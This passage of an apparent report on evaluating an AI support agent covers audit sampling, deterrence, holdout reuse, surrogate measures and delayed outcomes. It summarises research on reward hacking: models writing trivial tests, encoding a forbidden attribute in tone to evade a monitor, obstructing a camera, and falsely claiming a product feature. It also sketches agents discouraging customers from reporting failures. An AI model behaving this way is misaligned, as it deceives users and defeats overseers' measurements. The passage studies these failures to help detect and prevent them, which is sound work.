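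Ameur and colleagues found the same problem in a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. They corrected every agent's score using the same two judge error rates, one for successes and one for failures. The corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 points on average, and the procedure never recovered the true ranking in 250 repetitions. With random audits of each agent's own work, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. The test still needs to be repeated with real agents and live judges.

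A company may also want to train its proxy metric on past audits, for instance by building a model that predicts lasting fixes from transcripts. If it then measures the model's errors on the same cases, it will underestimate them, because the model was trained on those cases. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies this dependence. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a remedy that doesn't require reserving some labels only for training. The usual method is to split the labelled cases into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. This protects the estimate, but if the company trains its agent on the new metric, information from the audits still reaches the agent.

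### Auditing risky cases more often

A company can make some cases more likely to be audited than others, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and no case has a chance of zero. It then weights each audited case by one divided by that case's chance.

Suppose the harm that occurs in 0.5% of conversations is a wrongly refused refund, and that 40 of the month's 50 cases fall among 1,000 conversations that mention refunds. The company audits 200 of these 1,000 and 200 of the other 9,000. Each audited refund conversation then represents five conversations and gets a weight of 5, while each of the others gets a weight of 45. The sample will almost certainly include at least one harmful case, whereas a uniform draw of 400 would have an 87% chance of including one. Because the sample will contain about eight harmful cases on average, an analyst who ignored the weights would report a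 harm rate of about 2%, four times the true rate.

This design makes the estimate of everything else less precise. If refund conversations and the rest have the same rate of lasting fixes, the margin of error for that rate, estimated from the audits alone, widens from 4.7 to about 6.0 points. A company with two questions may need two sample designs or a compromise between them.

Unequal sampling can also make the estimate of the overall rate more precise. The best plan, *Neyman allocation*, audits each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, so it audits the smallest share of a group whose outcomes are already clear from existing data. In the running example, the dashboard counts every lasting fix as resolved. If the company spent 360 audits on the 8,000 conversations counted as resolved and 40 on the rest, its margin of error would be about 3.2 percentage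 points. It still needs those 40 to find out if the dashboard starts to miss lasting fixes. The company has to learn the right proportions from a pilot audit, and the gain may be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the variance under uniform auditing was only 7.7% higher than under the ideal plan.

### Customers who do not answer

Even when auditors choose at random which customers to call, the customers who answer may not be representative. Suppose auditors call 400 randomly chosen customers to ask whether their problem stayed fixed. Of these, 280 answer and 210 say yes, a rate of 75%. If the problem actually stayed fixed for 260 of the 400, or 65%, the survey overstates the rate by ten percentage points. This could easily happen, since customers whose problem came back may have left for a competitor and have no reason to take the call.

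Without further assumptions, the 120 who did not answer could all have working routers or all have broken ones. The rate among the 400 is therefore between 210/400 and 330/400, or 52.5% and 82.5%, before accounting for sampling error. This range includes the dashboard's 80%, so the audit no longer refutes it. Calling 4,000 customers would reduce the sampling error, but if 30% of them still did not answer, the range would still be 30 percentage points wide.

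Ameur and colleagues derive the same kind of interval for cases where nobody has been able to check the judge. Its width equals the share of such cases. In their example that share is 20%, and the interval runs from 44.5% to 64.5%, which includes the true value of 52.5%. Extrapolating from the judge's accuracy on short runs gives 43.1%, which is below the interval.

The best remedy is an audit channel that does not need the customer's cooperation, such as a remote line test. Otherwise, the company can draw 30 of the 120 silent customers at random, try much harder to reach them, and count each one four times. It should also compare response rates between versions of the agent, because an agent can improve its audit result without interfering with the audit if it annoys customers whose problems it hasn't solved until they ignore the company's calls.

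### When an audit deters gaming

An audit can also discourage gaming, provided that someone stands to lose from being caught. Let a be the chance that auditors check a case, g the gain from gaming it undetected and l the loss if they catch it. Gaming then brings (1 − a)g − al on average, and it stops paying when

a > g/(g + l).

If the loss from being caught gaming equals the gain from getting away with it, auditors have to check more than half of all cases to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, checking more than 10% is enough. Auditors who miss some gaming in the cases they check need a higher rate, because deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught.

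Suppose an outside vendor runs the support agent and earns €2 for each conversation that the dashboard counts as resolved. With 400 audits among 10,000 conversations, the audit rate a is 4%, and gaming loses the vendor money on average once the penalty exceeds €48 on top of the lost €2. At exactly €48, the vendor's expected income is the same as if the company paid only for lasting fixes. The 1,500 wrongly counted conversations bring in €3,000, and auditors find about 60 of them, which cost the vendor €50 each, or about €3,000 in total. The company does not have to decide which of the 60 were gaming and which were honest mistakes.

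At a million conversations a month, the same 400 audits would measure the outcome just as precisely, but the penalty needed to deter gaming would be about €5,000 per case. An audit large enough to measure the outcome can therefore be far too small to deter gaming. The company can make a small audit a stronger deterrent by applying the penalty to the vendor's whole contract, because a vendor that games 0.5% of conversations has an 87% chance of at least one appearing among 400 audits, however many conversations there are in total.

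Heavier penalties can have a perverse effect if the auditor also responds to incentives. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, adapt the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime to a pair of AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to check. In their model, the solver and the auditor are in balance when the share of honest answers is

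(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The solver's penalty does not appear in this formula, so its severity does not change the share of honest answers at the balance point. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 on each audit and loses nothing from false alarms, that share is 90%. A more severe penalty only lowers the rate of auditing needed to keep the solver indifferent between honesty and cheating. If every answer were honest, an auditor paid by the catch would have no reason to audit. Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance is generally unstable and propose adjusting the rewards continually. It is simpler for a company to fix the number of audits in advance and pay the auditors for doing them, whatever they find.

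All of this assumes that the penalty changes somebody's behaviour. The vendor's managers can respond to a fine by rewriting the agent's instructions, but a model with fixed weights does not learn from a fine. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that a training signal makes a behaviour more likely. By that definition, auditing a model that nobody is training gives it no incentive. The model might still act differently if its instructions mention audits, but its reaction would depend on its earlier training, and the formula cannot predict it.

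To deter the model itself, the company would have to train it on the audit results, and the audit would no longer be held out from training. Agarwal and colleagues trained their solver and auditor together, using a small open model that wrote code, and cut its hallucinations by 52% relative to their best baselines. This is evidence that audits can be useful in training, but the auditor's verdicts could no longer be an independent measure of the solver.

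A company that wants both effects can make two separate draws. It can use the first for penalties or training, announce that draw's audit rate, and concentrate it on suspicious cases. It can keep the second as its held-out audit. A later section covers field trials that test how far audits deter human workers and officials.

### How repeated use wears an audit out

Even without penalties or training, an audit becomes less accurate when a company uses it to choose between versions, because the highest audit result overstates the winner's true rate, as the highest dashboard score does. Suppose twenty versions of the support agent would each fix 65% of problems, and auditors check 400 separate conversations for each version. The standard error of each result is 2.4 points, and the highest of twenty independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. On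 average, the winner will therefore appear to fix about 69.5% of problems, which is 4.5 points too high. The overstatement would be 1.3 points with two versions and about 6 points with a hundred.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models based on users' votes between two models' answers. A few providers could test many variants privately and publish only the best one. In a simulation, this let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

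The straightforward remedy is to audit the winner again on a fresh sample and report only the second result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of a limited set of cases by splitting it repeatedly. It uses one part of each split to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the result, then averages over the splits. In the paper's experiments with eleven open-weight models, reporting the score used to pick the winner could reverse the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default settings.

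Checking an audit's running result every day and stopping when it looks decisive is another form of selection, and the usual margin of error no longer holds. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each, checking the result after every case. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals designed to hold at every check, did so in 99.5%. This method requires the agent to stay the same throughout, so auditors have to start again after an update.

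Live audits get fresh cases every month, so repeated use makes them less unreliable than a stored set of past cases with known answers that a company replays against each new version. If developers see the score after every change and keep what raises it, their later choices depend on chance features of that set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could truly predict better than 50%. An analyst checked each attribute's correlation with the labels in the training data against the stored test set, called the *holdout*, and then selected the 500 attributes with the best training correlations. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout because it combined hundreds of these checks, each of which had revealed a little about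 the holdout.

Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, limits what each question reveals about the holdout data. The developers estimate a quantity, such as a version's success rate, on their own data before submitting it. A program compares this estimate with the holdout result.

1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the developers' own figure.
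2. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Developers whose estimates are sound learn almost nothing new about the holdout, so they can ask a huge number of questions. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of bad estimates grows more slowly than the square of that size. The noise limits how much any single stored case can influence the answers. In the experiment, the method prevented the false 63%, although Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold than their proof requires.

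The dashboard would be a poor source of estimates for this scheme because it is 15 points too high, so every question would use up some of the budget. The company would do better to submit the dashboard rate minus its known error. Questions would then use up budget mainly when a new version had changed the error, which is also when the company most needs a warning.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions. It announces a new score, rounded, only if the score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement must be at least 0.05, a participant can improve only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test cases. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and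 n the number of test cases. Under the method that the competition site Kaggle then used, it could grow with the square root of k. The protection weakens if one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams in one company could cause the same problem by sharing their scores.

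The guarantees are loose at the scale of an ordinary audit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter Ladder that reveals only whether a submission improved on the best so far. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, its general bound guarantees an error of at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 400 cases, the same formula gives 8 and 17 points. A company with a small budget is better off buying a fresh sample for the few decisions that matter. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, turning the used one into a development set.

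In practice, reusing test sets has often done less harm than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews studies that built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new sets, mostly because their images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had overfitted. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that Kaggle's public rankings also predicted the order on private data well.

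Bertran and colleagues suggest that public benchmarks have a good record because successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for fitting the accidents of a test set. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, compressed each strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments) and found that fresh agents could largely reproduce the performance from the prompt. But when they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A company whose agent, or whose automated tuning, optimises directly against the audit therefore has little reason to be reassured by the record of public benchmarks.

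Fresh cases and limited feedback protect against overfitting to a particular sample, but a version that neglects what the auditors never check will still pass. To find this, the company has to change what the auditors check, change the auditors, or wait until the consequences show.

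## What waiting for a later outcome gains and costs

Waiting brings more of an agent's failures to light, but a version that performs badly does harm in the meantime. In the running example, the dashboard counts 8,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations as resolved, and 1,500 of those verdicts are false. Suppose that these 1,500 customers come back gradually, and that the share who have come back L days after the dashboard's verdict is 1 − e^(−L/10). This curve is invented, like the rest of the example. If the company takes every returning customer off the resolved count, the measured rate on day L is

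65% + 15% × e^(−L/10).

### Three costs of choosing a lag

| Days waited | False resolutions that have surfaced | Measured rate | Error | New false resolutions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 78.6% | 13.6 points | 50 |
| 7 | 50% | 72.4% | 7.4 points | 350 |
| 30 | 95% | 65.7% | 0.7 points | 1,500 |

An early measurement has a large error because most of the false resolutions have yet to come to light, but waiting lets a bad version keep running. At 1,500 false resolutions a month, replacing that version a day sooner would prevent about 50 of them if the replacement made none, or about 25 if it made half as many.

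The error shrinks more slowly the longer the wait, while the harm per day stays the same. Waiting a second week removes another 3.7 points of error but allows 350 more false resolutions. Waiting a week beyond day 30 allows just as many and removes only 0.4 points.

A longer lag can also add noise. Thirty-five days after a new version launches, a 7-day measure covers 28 days of conversations (about 9,300), but a 30-day measure covers only five days (about 1,700). Unrelated events also accumulate: if 2% of customers develop a new fault each month, about 11% of lasting fixes will look like failures after six months. In a randomised comparison of two versions, these new faults affect both alike, so they don't favour either version, but they make a real difference harder to detect.

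The company can reduce the harm by giving a new version only a tenth of the conversations. The new version then causes about 5 false resolutions a day instead of 50, and takes 12 days to handle 400 conversations. The company still has to wait for the outcomes of the last conversations to mature. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) note, about tests of marketing messages at an online marketplace, that more traffic lets a test detect smaller differences but does not make an outcome mature any faster.

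An early figure can be enough to reject a version even when it is not enough to approve one. In this example the measured rate can only fall over time, so a version that measures 60% on day 1 will not end up above 60%. The company can withdraw it immediately and wait for later figures only on versions that look good.

### Estimating the late result from an early one

A *surrogate* is an early measure used to predict a later outcome. By day 7, about 755 of the 1,500 customers with false resolutions have come back. If the company has followed earlier groups of customers for several months, it knows that 50.3% of false resolutions surface within a week. It can then divide 755 by 0.503 to estimate 1,500 false resolutions. Subtracting these from 8,000 leaves 6,500, which gives the correct rate of 65% more than three weeks before the 30-day measure is ready.

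The correction increases random error, because each customer who has returned by day 7 also counts for one who has not returned yet. If the company follows up 400 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of error after scaling is 5.1 points on day 7, compared with 3.6 points on day 30. On day 1 the margin is 12.2 points, because each returning customer then counts for more than ten.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when an early measure can replace a late one. It requires the late outcome to be independent of the treatment once the early measure is known. For the support agent, this means that two customers with the same record on day 7 have the same chance of a lasting fix, whichever version served them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) breaks the criterion into two requirements. The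 treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measure, and no hidden factor may influence both the early measure and the late outcome.

A single early measure rarely meets the first requirement, so Susan Athey and others proposed combining many into a *surrogate index*. An analyst uses past data to estimate the expected late outcome for each combination of early measures S and customer characteristics X:

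index(S, X) = E[late outcome | S, X].

In a new experiment, the analyst computes the index for every customer and compares the averages of the two groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. Assignment to the groups must be as good as random, Prentice's criterion must hold, and the past data must be comparable with the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that comparability means early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the past data and the new experiment.

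Prentice's criterion can fail even if the agent does not game the measure. Of the 7,245 conversations that still count as resolved on day 7, 6,500 (89.7%) are lasting fixes. An index based on this record alone gives 0.897 to each quiet customer, meaning one who has not returned, and 0 to each one who has. Suppose an honest new version makes only 500 false resolutions among its 8,000, so that its true rate is 75%. About 7,750 customers are quiet on day 7, and the index predicts a rate of 69.5%. It misses more than half of the ten-point improvement because quiet customers of the new version are more likely to have a lasting fix than quiet customers of the old one. Scaling up by the curve still gives 75%, because that method requires only that false resolutions surface at the same pace. An index with better early measures, such as a line test on day 7, would come closer to the true rate.

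Surrogate indices have done well in some practical tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index's estimates with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. By contrast, targeting customers to maximise their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

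### When the agent changes the curve

The scaled figure is right only if the agent doesn't change how quickly customers return. Suppose a new version fixes no more problems than the old one but tells customers that a repair may take a few weeks to settle. They come back more slowly, so the share who have returned by day L is now 1 − e^(−L/30). By day 7, only about 312 of the 1,500 have returned. Dividing by the old 0.503 gives 620 false resolutions and a rate of 73.8%, which is almost nine points too high. Even the plain 30-day measure now gives 70.5%.

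The company could notice this change by comparing weeks. The number of customers who return in the second week is 50% of the first week's number under the old curve and 79% under the new one. But if the agent instead convinces half of the 1,500 customers that contacting the company again is pointless, and the rest return at the old pace, the weekly pattern looks normal. The scaled estimate then stays at 72.5% however long the company waits. Only a check that does not depend on the customer's return, such as a line test, would reveal the failures.

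A hidden factor can mislead the company in a similar way. Technically skilled customers may stay quiet and also repair recurring faults themselves, so in past data, silence on day 7 is associated with a lasting fix. A version that makes other customers quiet does not give them those skills, so their faults may still recur. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* warns that ignoring such a factor makes surrogate-based estimates overstate the true long-term effect. In the worst case, known as the *surrogate paradox*, a change improves an early measure that normally goes with a good outcome but makes the outcome worse.

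### How often early and late results disagree

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about judging slow outcomes from short tests. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that a change that helps at first seldom becomes harmful later. At Netflix, for instance, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

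High agreement is easier to reach when most tests show no significant effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) also analysed Netflix tests, and about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. Of the changes that Netflix would launch based on a surrogate index, 79% were also supported by the two-month results. Of the changes supported by the two-month results, 65% would be launched based on the index. Netflix would therefore need to run about 53% more tests at two weeks to find as many good changes, but it might still benefit because each test takes about a quarter of the time.

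Reversals do occur, mostly with a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait mattered most. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but by three months watch time had risen above that of a comparison group.

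These exceptions are rare, but they matter for AI agents. A clickbait headline raises an early measure but disappoints people later, much as a false assurance does. The platforms' record mostly covers changes that engineers expected to help, but an agent trained on the early measure is likely to find more changes that raise it at the expense of later results. The workshop did not examine this.

An early effect can also have the right sign but the wrong size. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Statistical methods for estimating Pandora's long-term effects from non-experimental data often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces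 a well-run long experiment, which is also needed to check any surrogate. For everyday decisions, the experts often preferred the short-run version of the metric they cared about to an elaborate index that nobody could explain. Evaluations of job-training programmes, covered in a later section, show how far early outcomes can mislead over several years.

### Learning before the outcomes arrive

A system that learns from late outcomes has a harder problem than an analyst, because it must keep making decisions while it waits. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, study a forecaster that predicts, for example, whether a buyer will finish an e-book within 90 days. Each prediction is one round. N is the number of different items, such as books, and D is the number of rounds before the forecaster learns an outcome.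 Its *regret* is the total amount by which its predictions are worse than those of the best forecaster with hindsight.

If the forecaster ignores early signs, its regret can grow with D × N. In the worst case, new books suddenly become popular one after another, and the forecaster makes D predictions about each before that book's first result arrives. If the forecaster also sees an early sign, such as how far the buyer has read after a day, it can split the task in two. It learns how each book affects early reading with almost no delay, and it learns how early reading relates to finishing. This second relation is the same for all books, so the forecaster waits through the long delay only once. Its regret then grows with D + N.

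The difference between D × N and D + N can be large. At 333 conversations a day, a 30-day lag is about 10,000 rounds, so if the support agent deals with 50 kinds of fault, D × N is 500,000 and D + N is 10,050. These are growth rates, not counts of mistakes, and the full formulas also include logarithms and the number of possible early signs. If items arrive at random from a stable mix, even a forecaster that ignores early signs has regret that grows with D + N.

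This result depends on the item affecting the outcome only through the early sign, a condition much like Prentice's. In a test on about 8,300 GitHub projects, the forecaster predicted whether a project would receive at least three updates in three weeks, and could use the first week's count as an early sign. After a sudden change in the mix of projects, forecasters that used the early sign recovered about two and a half weeks sooner. In a second test, on items from an online marketplace, the condition did not quite hold, so when the mix of items was stable, the strict two-part forecaster did worse than one that ignored early signs. Adding a correction for each item removed the disadvantage.

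Unlike the forecaster, which only predicts, a *bandit* algorithm chooses among options and gets results only for those it has chosen. Spotify uses this approach to recommend new podcasts. It aims for lasting interest, measured as the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after discovering it. If Spotify waited for complete results, it would learn nothing about a show for the show's first two months.

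McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, designed an algorithm that works in three steps.

1. It learns from older shows how listening on early days relates to listening on later ones.
2. Each day, it updates its estimate for every new show from whatever part of the 59 days it has seen, and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is.
3. To choose a show, it draws a plausible value for each from these estimates and recommends the one with the highest draw. Uncertain shows therefore still get a chance.

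The data came from 8.77 million listening records. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows in the average number of days listeners returned, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of recommendations from 200 new shows. An algorithm that only checked whether listeners came back the next day did about as well as the new method for a month, then stopped improving. One that waited for complete results did poorly for the first 60 days. The new method came close to a hypothetical algorithm that received every complete result immediately.

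Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on the algorithm's regret in the longer *Impatient Bandits*. This limit equals the limit for an algorithm that waits for the final result, multiplied by e^(−V), where V is the amount of information the early data carry about that result. Early data do not help if V is 0, and they lower the limit by 63% if V is 1.

The paper also reports a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users. The comparison system used only complete 60-day records and gave new shows a standard score. For recently released shows, using partial records increased discoveries per recommendation shown by nearly 30% and listening days over the following 60 days by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days rose by 7%, but discoveries fell slightly. The total number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gain came from recommending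 better shows. The live system did not deliberately try uncertain shows, so the test supports using partial records but not the whole algorithm.

These gains depend on what the system has learned from older shows. In a simulation without that knowledge, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited for complete results. An AI agent trained on early signs may also learn to produce those signs, whereas a podcast cannot adjust its listeners' first week to look like the start of a lasting habit. The Spotify results are good evidence that partial outcomes speed up a choice between options that stay the same, but they give little reason to expect this when the options adapt to the measure.

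### An early reward that points the wrong way

Lee and colleagues describe how such a system can go wrong at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. A bandit algorithm chose which of about five push notifications to send to each user. The company cared about conversions (valuable actions such as a purchase) within 30 days, but trained the algorithm on a same-day signal. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, but messages that produced more of the signal tended to produce fewer conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The algorithm was therefore learning to send the messages that led to the fewest conversions.

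With only five messages, that correlation is very uncertain, and Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote. In their simulated data, where they knew the truth, the early signal had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome across individual users, but choosing the message with the best signal gave results 50% worse than choosing at random. The support company should therefore compare averages across versions of its agent. Customers who are quiet on day 1 may well be more likely to have a lasting fix, even if the version with the most quiet customers gets that result by talking them out of complaining.

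*Offline evaluation*, which checks a policy on stored records, has other weaknesses. If each recipient was sent one of five messages at random, a new rule for choosing messages matches the record in only about a fifth of cases, so the estimate of its value is noisy. Using a model to fill in the missing results can make the estimate look precise even when it is wrong. On click data from a Japanese fashion site, such a model gave an interval about 20 times narrower than the standard methods did, but the interval missed the true value.

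Offline evaluation can also fail to show how fast a system will learn. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards with the same best choice, one visible after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. A single estimate from all the stored data showed them as equal. When the researchers replayed the data step by step, the algorithm with the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead before both settled. Delaying the reward also slowed learning, and with a 14-day delay the algorithm had not settled by day 60. A late measure can therefore be right for judging a system but too slow or too sparse for training it.

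Thumbtack later ran a live test with a reward chosen by these checks. A one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. The test showed no overall business gain, which Lee and colleagues attribute to messages that barely differed for most users who converted. They did not randomly assign users to algorithms trained on different rewards, so they have not shown directly that the better reward leads to better results.

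### Why training on distant outcomes can backfire

The main objection to late outcomes is that training on them can teach an agent to influence the measurement. Ordinary RL passes a reward back to all the earlier actions that helped produce it, so an agent can learn to do this in the same way it learns to plan ahead. Suppose the company trains its support agent on whether customers come back within 30 days. The agent then gains from anything that prevents a recorded return, such as a warning that another repair may cost money, a referral to a phone line that the records don't cover, or a soothing message on day 25. A one-day measure rewards some of the same behaviour but leaves much less time for it.

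A longer lag therefore helps when a false impression fades by itself, but it can hurt when the agent can renew that impression. The company can limit this risk by counting the lag from when the agent loses access to the case and the customer, rather than from its first reply.

*MONA*, which an earlier section introduced, removes the later outcome from training altogether. At step i, ordinary RL maximises

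rᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards,

while *MONA* maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, if the overseer approves them. The paper proves, using a causal influence diagram, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

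*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested its method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them, but nothing for tests that covered the whole task. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests that it never saw. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests, even though each of its steps received the same feedback as in ordinary RL.

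In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL evaded the monitor by encoding nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, that model's score fell sharply, but the *MONA* model's score did not. The *MONA* model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

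In the third setting, an agent had to push one block into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task once it saw the block in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then collect the reward twice. An agent that optimised only one step at a time, with good forecasts from the overseer, did the task as intended.

In a further experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an observed result. A fixed copy of the decision-making model read each rewritten application, and the quality of its decision became the approval score. The agent still optimised only one step, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone of the applications because the fixed copy responded to the hints. Shortening the agent's planning horizon did not prevent this once its approval depended on a later outcome.

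These experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers designed all three settings to make a multi-step hack possible, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. *MONA* does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests. An agent that learns only from an overseer's forecasts will also not discover good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The researchers advise against using the method on current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

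A competing approach gives raters *hindsight* by showing them the simulated consequences of an answer before they score it. This can expose flattery that looks helpful at first, a single-step hack that *MONA* does not address. *MONA* favors forecasts for more capable future systems, because feedback based on consequences gives an agent a reason to shape those consequences. Which danger is greater depends on how much the agent can affect the consequences that raters see. It has little influence over a faithful, separate simulation, but much more over a customer it can keep messaging.

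### Judging with a late measure without training on it

The objection is much weaker if the company uses the late outcome only to judge the agent, not to train it. A false assurance may still distort a 30-day measure, but the agent has not learned to give one by being trained on that measure. Choosing between a few versions a year still creates some pressure toward false assurances, but far less than thousands of training updates would.

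Late outcomes, like audit results, can also influence the agent's training indirectly, for instance if the company fits a surrogate index to its 30-day results and trains the next version to raise the index. Training then rewards the agent for producing whatever early signs raise the index, so the index could rise without any improvement for customers.

To detect this, the company can follow a random sample of each new version's conversations to day 30, keep those results out of both the index and the training data, and compare them with the index's day-7 forecast. If the forecast is too high for the new version but was accurate for the old one, the agent has probably changed the relation the index depends on. The day-30 check should include a line test, to catch customers who have given up on the company.

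## Controlled experiments that compare an immediate measure with a later or separate one

Researchers need a second measure to find out how far an early measure differs from the outcome. They have taken both in experiments with shoppers, school students and programmers. Because they randomly assigned people or tasks to different conditions, they could also see whether the two measures would lead to different choices.

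### Rating a shopping assistant before and after the outcome

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People usually rate an answer immediately, so when the answer is advice, they must guess how well it will turn out, and the model can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose *hindsight simulation*, which the previous section contrasted with *MONA*. A language model simulates what the user does next and what results, and the rater sees this before giving feedback.

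They define two values. Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, z the user's state of mind, and U(s, z) how well things then go for the user.

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's own beliefs
hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

The user's state of mind affects the user's decision in both the foresight and hindsight values. In the foresight value, it also affects how well the user expects the decision to turn out, which gives the assistant an incentive to raise false hopes. Decoupled approval separates the action from the feedback, while hindsight simulation separates the assistant's claims from the rater's forecast.

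In one test dialogue, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The product data listed a $1,438 set as 8K and gave no resolution for a $1,010 set. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer chose it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set. Suppose a good purchase is worth 1, a useless one is worth −1, and the $1,010 set has a 20% chance of being 8K (an invented figure). A customer who believes that set is 8K expects a value of 1, while the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

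Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead a simulation has to run. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and rewards per step vary within a range R, then comparing two assistants on only the first N steps gives a difference that is off by at most γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 9R for N = 0 and about 0.4R for N = 30. The bound covers only the error from leaving out later consequences, and assumes that the simulated ones are accurate.

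In the training experiments, two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the assistant, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Each customer had one absolute requirement and a choice of three products. Only the assistant could see the table of prices and features, so the customer had to ask about them. Customers compared conversations from two shops and chose the better one, either immediately or after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 such comparisons. They scored *true utility* from the product table: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

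| Feedback used to train Llama-2-7B | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

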